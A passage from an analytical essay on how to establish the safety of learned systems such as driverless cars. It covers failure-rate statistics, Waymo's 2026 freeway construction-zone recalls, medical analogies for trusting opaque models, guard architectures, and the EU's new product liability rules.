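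Engineers reach such numbers by deduction. Suppose an aircraft needs only one of its three hydraulic systems, and each fails about once in 1,000 hours. If the failures are independent, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. A few thousand hours of testing can support the figure for each system, and engineers can check that the failures are independent by tracing the pipes and power supplies. The assumption of independence proved wrong in 1989, when an engine on United Airlines Flight 232 broke apart and the debris disabled all three hydraulic systems. Once investigators had found the false assumption, they knew what to change.

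Bloomfield and Rushby argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) that very high confidence always requires this kind of near-complete understanding of a design, supported by testing. They consider such understanding currently infeasible for learned components, whose developers arrive at the behaviour by experiment and cannot see how the component produces it.

Even partial understanding of a system makes its record more informative, as Lorenzo Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo showed in 2013. Suppose engineers who have studied a design are 90% sure that it contains no dangerous fault, but have no idea how often such a fault would cause a failure. The system then runs for n miles without failing. A fault that causes frequent failures would probably have shown up, and one that causes very rare failures will probably stay hidden for another n miles. Even at the worst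 rate in between, the chance of a failure in the next n miles is only 2.6%. With the clean record alone, the failure rate could be as high as 3/n per mile, which would mean a 95% chance of at least one failure over the same distance. But the engineers' 90% confidence has to come from evidence other than the mileage.

The National Academies define safety as keeping risk below the level that society tolerates. That level differs between settings, and engineers, companies, regulators and the public have to work it out together. People already tolerate far more risk on the road than in the air, so a safety record that is good enough for a driverless taxi could still be inadequate for certifying an aircraft autopilot.

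### New software and unfamiliar roads

The 3/n rule is valid only if future miles resemble past ones. New software breaks that condition, because a change that fixes one behaviour can alter others. Suppose a fleet drives 5 million miles a week and gets new software every four weeks. Each version drives only 20 million miles. Even if nobody dies in those miles, the upper bound on that version's death rate is 15 per 100 million miles, more than 12 times the human rate.

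Waymo combines the miles driven by all versions of its system. It defends this as standard practice in research on safety features such as automatic braking, and adds that it evaluates each version before release. Combining the miles is reasonable if successive versions drive similarly, but the evidence that they do comes from the company's testing, not from the mileage.

Unfamiliar roads cause distribution shift, which weakens the inference in the same way. The National Academies note that the usual methods for arguing that a system is safe depend on using it in environments like those its designers considered. Waymo's 82% figure excludes freeways, so it is not evidence of how the cars handle a closed freeway lane.

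NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted in July, lists six occasions in April 2026 when the company's cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where work was under way. Waymo stopped driving on freeways, updated the software and began returning to them on 25 June.

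The report attributes the failures to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone. A car with the first fault detects the cones but gives them too little weight, while a car with the second does not recognise the closure. The "and/or" leaves open which fault affected which car, and the form's space for describing the cause is blank. The update addressed both possibilities and also made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone.

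It did not prevent further incidents. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, when three cars entered an active construction zone on Highway 101. The next day, a Waymo drove onto the shoulder of another freeway to try to pass police cars that were holding back traffic.

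On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) quotes the department calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". To return, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes the California halt as the company's second there in a year. Waymo also recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles, and by the end of November its only remedy was to keep them off freeways.

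According to Waymo, the cars hit nothing and nobody was hurt in these incidents. All these trips would therefore count as successes in a record of crashes alone. The regulator acted without waiting for an injury because it already knew what happens when a car hits a road worker at speed.

Flooded roads caused trouble as well as freeway closures. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers a fault that Waymo reported in May, in which cars on faster roads might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. A driver who understands why deep water is dangerous would know to stop even without having experienced a flood. Someone relying on the cars' record could learn how they handle a flood only by testing them in one or waiting for one.

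### London's argument from medicine

Doctors have long relied on treatments that nobody could explain. Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, uses this to defend opaque models in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but John Vane didn't show how it relieves pain until 1971. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for decades and still don't know exactly why it steadies mood. Good evidence that these drugs help patients is enough to justify using them.

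London adds that medical theories about causes are often incomplete or wrong, so a convincing explanation can be a worse guide than a careful test. Insisting on understandable models even when they are less accurate could therefore harm patients. He recommends that regulators limit each learned system to tasks where tests have shown it to be accurate and reliable.

A trial from around 1990 supports his point about explanations. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning sign of sudden death, so doctors gave patients drugs to suppress the irregular beats. The reasoning was easy to follow, and the drugs did what they were meant to do. But 63 of the 755 patients who took them died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo.

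The usual reply is that if we know the mechanism behind a result, we can tell where else the result will hold. The philosopher Daniel Steel gives an example in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). Aflatoxin, a poison from mould, causes liver cancer in rats but has little effect on mice. The animal experiments alone cannot show which species is the better guide to humans. Toxicologists compared how the livers of all three species process the poison, and found that humans are more like rats than mice in the steps that matter.

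Aspirin is another example. It permanently disables an enzyme in platelets, the blood cells that form clots. Platelets can't make more of the enzyme, so a small daily dose is enough to help prevent heart attacks. Ibuprofen also relieves pain by blocking this enzyme, but only for a few hours. Without knowing the mechanism, a doctor might expect ibuprofen to protect the heart as well as aspirin does, since both drugs relieve pain.

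London's recommendation partly answers this objection. If a company may use a system only for tasks on which it has tested the system, success on city streets does not give it permission to operate on freeways. But someone has to decide whether a freeway with a closed lane, or one where police are holding back traffic, counts as the same task as an open freeway. With the following-distance rule, an engineer can see that a wet road changes the braking rate and recalculate the gap. Nobody has a list of the conditions that matter for a learned driver, and companies may discover that a condition matters only when their cars handle it wrongly.

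Two differences also weaken the analogy between driving software and aspirin. An aspirin tablet made today contains the same compound as the ones in the trials, whereas Waymo's software keeps changing. Researchers test drugs by giving them to randomly chosen patients, but nobody randomly assigned trips to Waymo or to human drivers, so the comparison between them depends on the adjustments for location and unreported crashes.

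### Guards around learned components

Bloomfield and Rushby propose surrounding the learned component with simpler guards that can block or override it, so that nobody has to explain the component or trust it because of its record. Engineers can build some of these guards conventionally and check their logic. The following-distance rule, for example, can override any speed that a learned system sets.

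Testing a learned driver and its guard separately greatly reduces the amount of testing. Suppose that the driver makes a dangerous choice once in 10,000 hours, and the guard fails to stop one such choice in 1,000. If the guard's failures are independent of the driver's, a dangerous choice gets through once in 10 million hours. Demonstrating that rate by testing the whole system would take about 30 million hours without a failure. Testing the parts separately would take roughly 30,000 hours for the driver and 3,000 dangerous choices, which could be simulated, for the guard.

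Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge the weak point of this plan. A guard for a car usually has to know where the other vehicles and people are, which is hard to find out without learned perception. If the guard relies on the same perception as the driver, they can fail together. Suppose that one in ten of the driver's dangerous choices happens because perception has missed something, and that the guard misses it too. The guard then fails to stop about 10% of dangerous choices instead of 0.1%, and one gets through about every 100,000 hours. That is about a hundred times as often as expected, even if an engineer has proved every step of the guard's reasoning.

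They suggest several ways to rely less on any one perception system. One is diversity, meaning the guard uses different sensors or separately developed software. This helps, but separate development doesn't guarantee independent failures. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which people independently wrote 27 versions of the same program. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than chance would predict. Research on adversarial examples found that neural networks trained on different data can share mistakes too.

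Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest dividing a system's operating conditions into narrow sets, as engineers do when they calculate following distances for ice. Within each set, engineers can design a guard using stronger assumptions. They also propose backing up each guard that uses learned perception with a simpler guard, and so on down to components that engineers can verify by conventional means.

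The freeway incidents show that a guard's reliability depends on what it has to perceive. Anyone can understand the rule "Never enter a closed lane", but a guard can enforce it only if it recognises the closure. For planned roadworks, it could check the car's position against a list of closures, and NHTSA records that Waymo's summer changes included better identification of planned construction zones. A list would not include a lane that police had closed a minute earlier. Waymo's current restriction keeps its cars off freeways altogether. This is easy to check because it requires only a map and the car's position, but it means Waymo can't offer freeway service.

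Bloomfield and Rushby contrast their approach with one that tries to make the learned components themselves trustworthy through careful training and testing. Guards for cars need perception, so Bloomfield and Rushby accept that engineers will have to combine the two approaches. A guard also can't prevent every accident caused by components that work as intended but interact badly. In Tempe, Uber had disabled Volvo's emergency braking, which could have acted as a guard, to avoid conflicts with its own system.

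### Liability when nobody can explain the failure

After an accident, an injured person may have to prove that a product was defective without knowing how it works. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) changes who is disadvantaged by that lack of knowledge. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The 1985 directive still covers older products.

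The new directive explicitly treats software as a product. The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but Article 10 sometimes requires courts to presume part of the case. A court must presume that a product is defective if, for example, the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence that the court has ordered it to produce, or the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use. A car that drove between cones into a closed lane and hit a worker might meet the second condition.

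A further presumption covers cases that are too complex to prove. A court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if two conditions hold even after the manufacturer has disclosed its evidence:

- The claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving the point, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity.
- The claimant shows that the defect or the causal link is likely.

The directive's introductory text gives machine learning as an example of complex technology. It also says that claimants must argue that the difficulty is excessive, but don't have to prove it or describe how the AI system works. Complexity alone does not meet the second condition. A patient harmed after a triage system gave a low score would still need some evidence that the system was probably at fault, such as similar errors with other patients.

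Manufacturers can rebut any of these presumptions. If a car braked according to an explicit formula, its manufacturer could use the recorded speeds and gap to show that the car did what it should have done, as long as the measurements were right. A manufacturer that couldn't explain its car's decision might point to its safety record instead. But a fleet average, even one of 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, doesn't show whether a defect caused the crash before the court. The manufacturer could also replay the crash with the same software and change one thing at a time, as investigators do, but it would be doing so to win the case.

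The directive also covers software updates. A manufacturer normally isn't liable if the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. It loses that defence if the defect came from an update under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed to keep the product safe. A company that releases new driving software every few weeks is therefore responsible for each version, including those with too few miles for a safety record.
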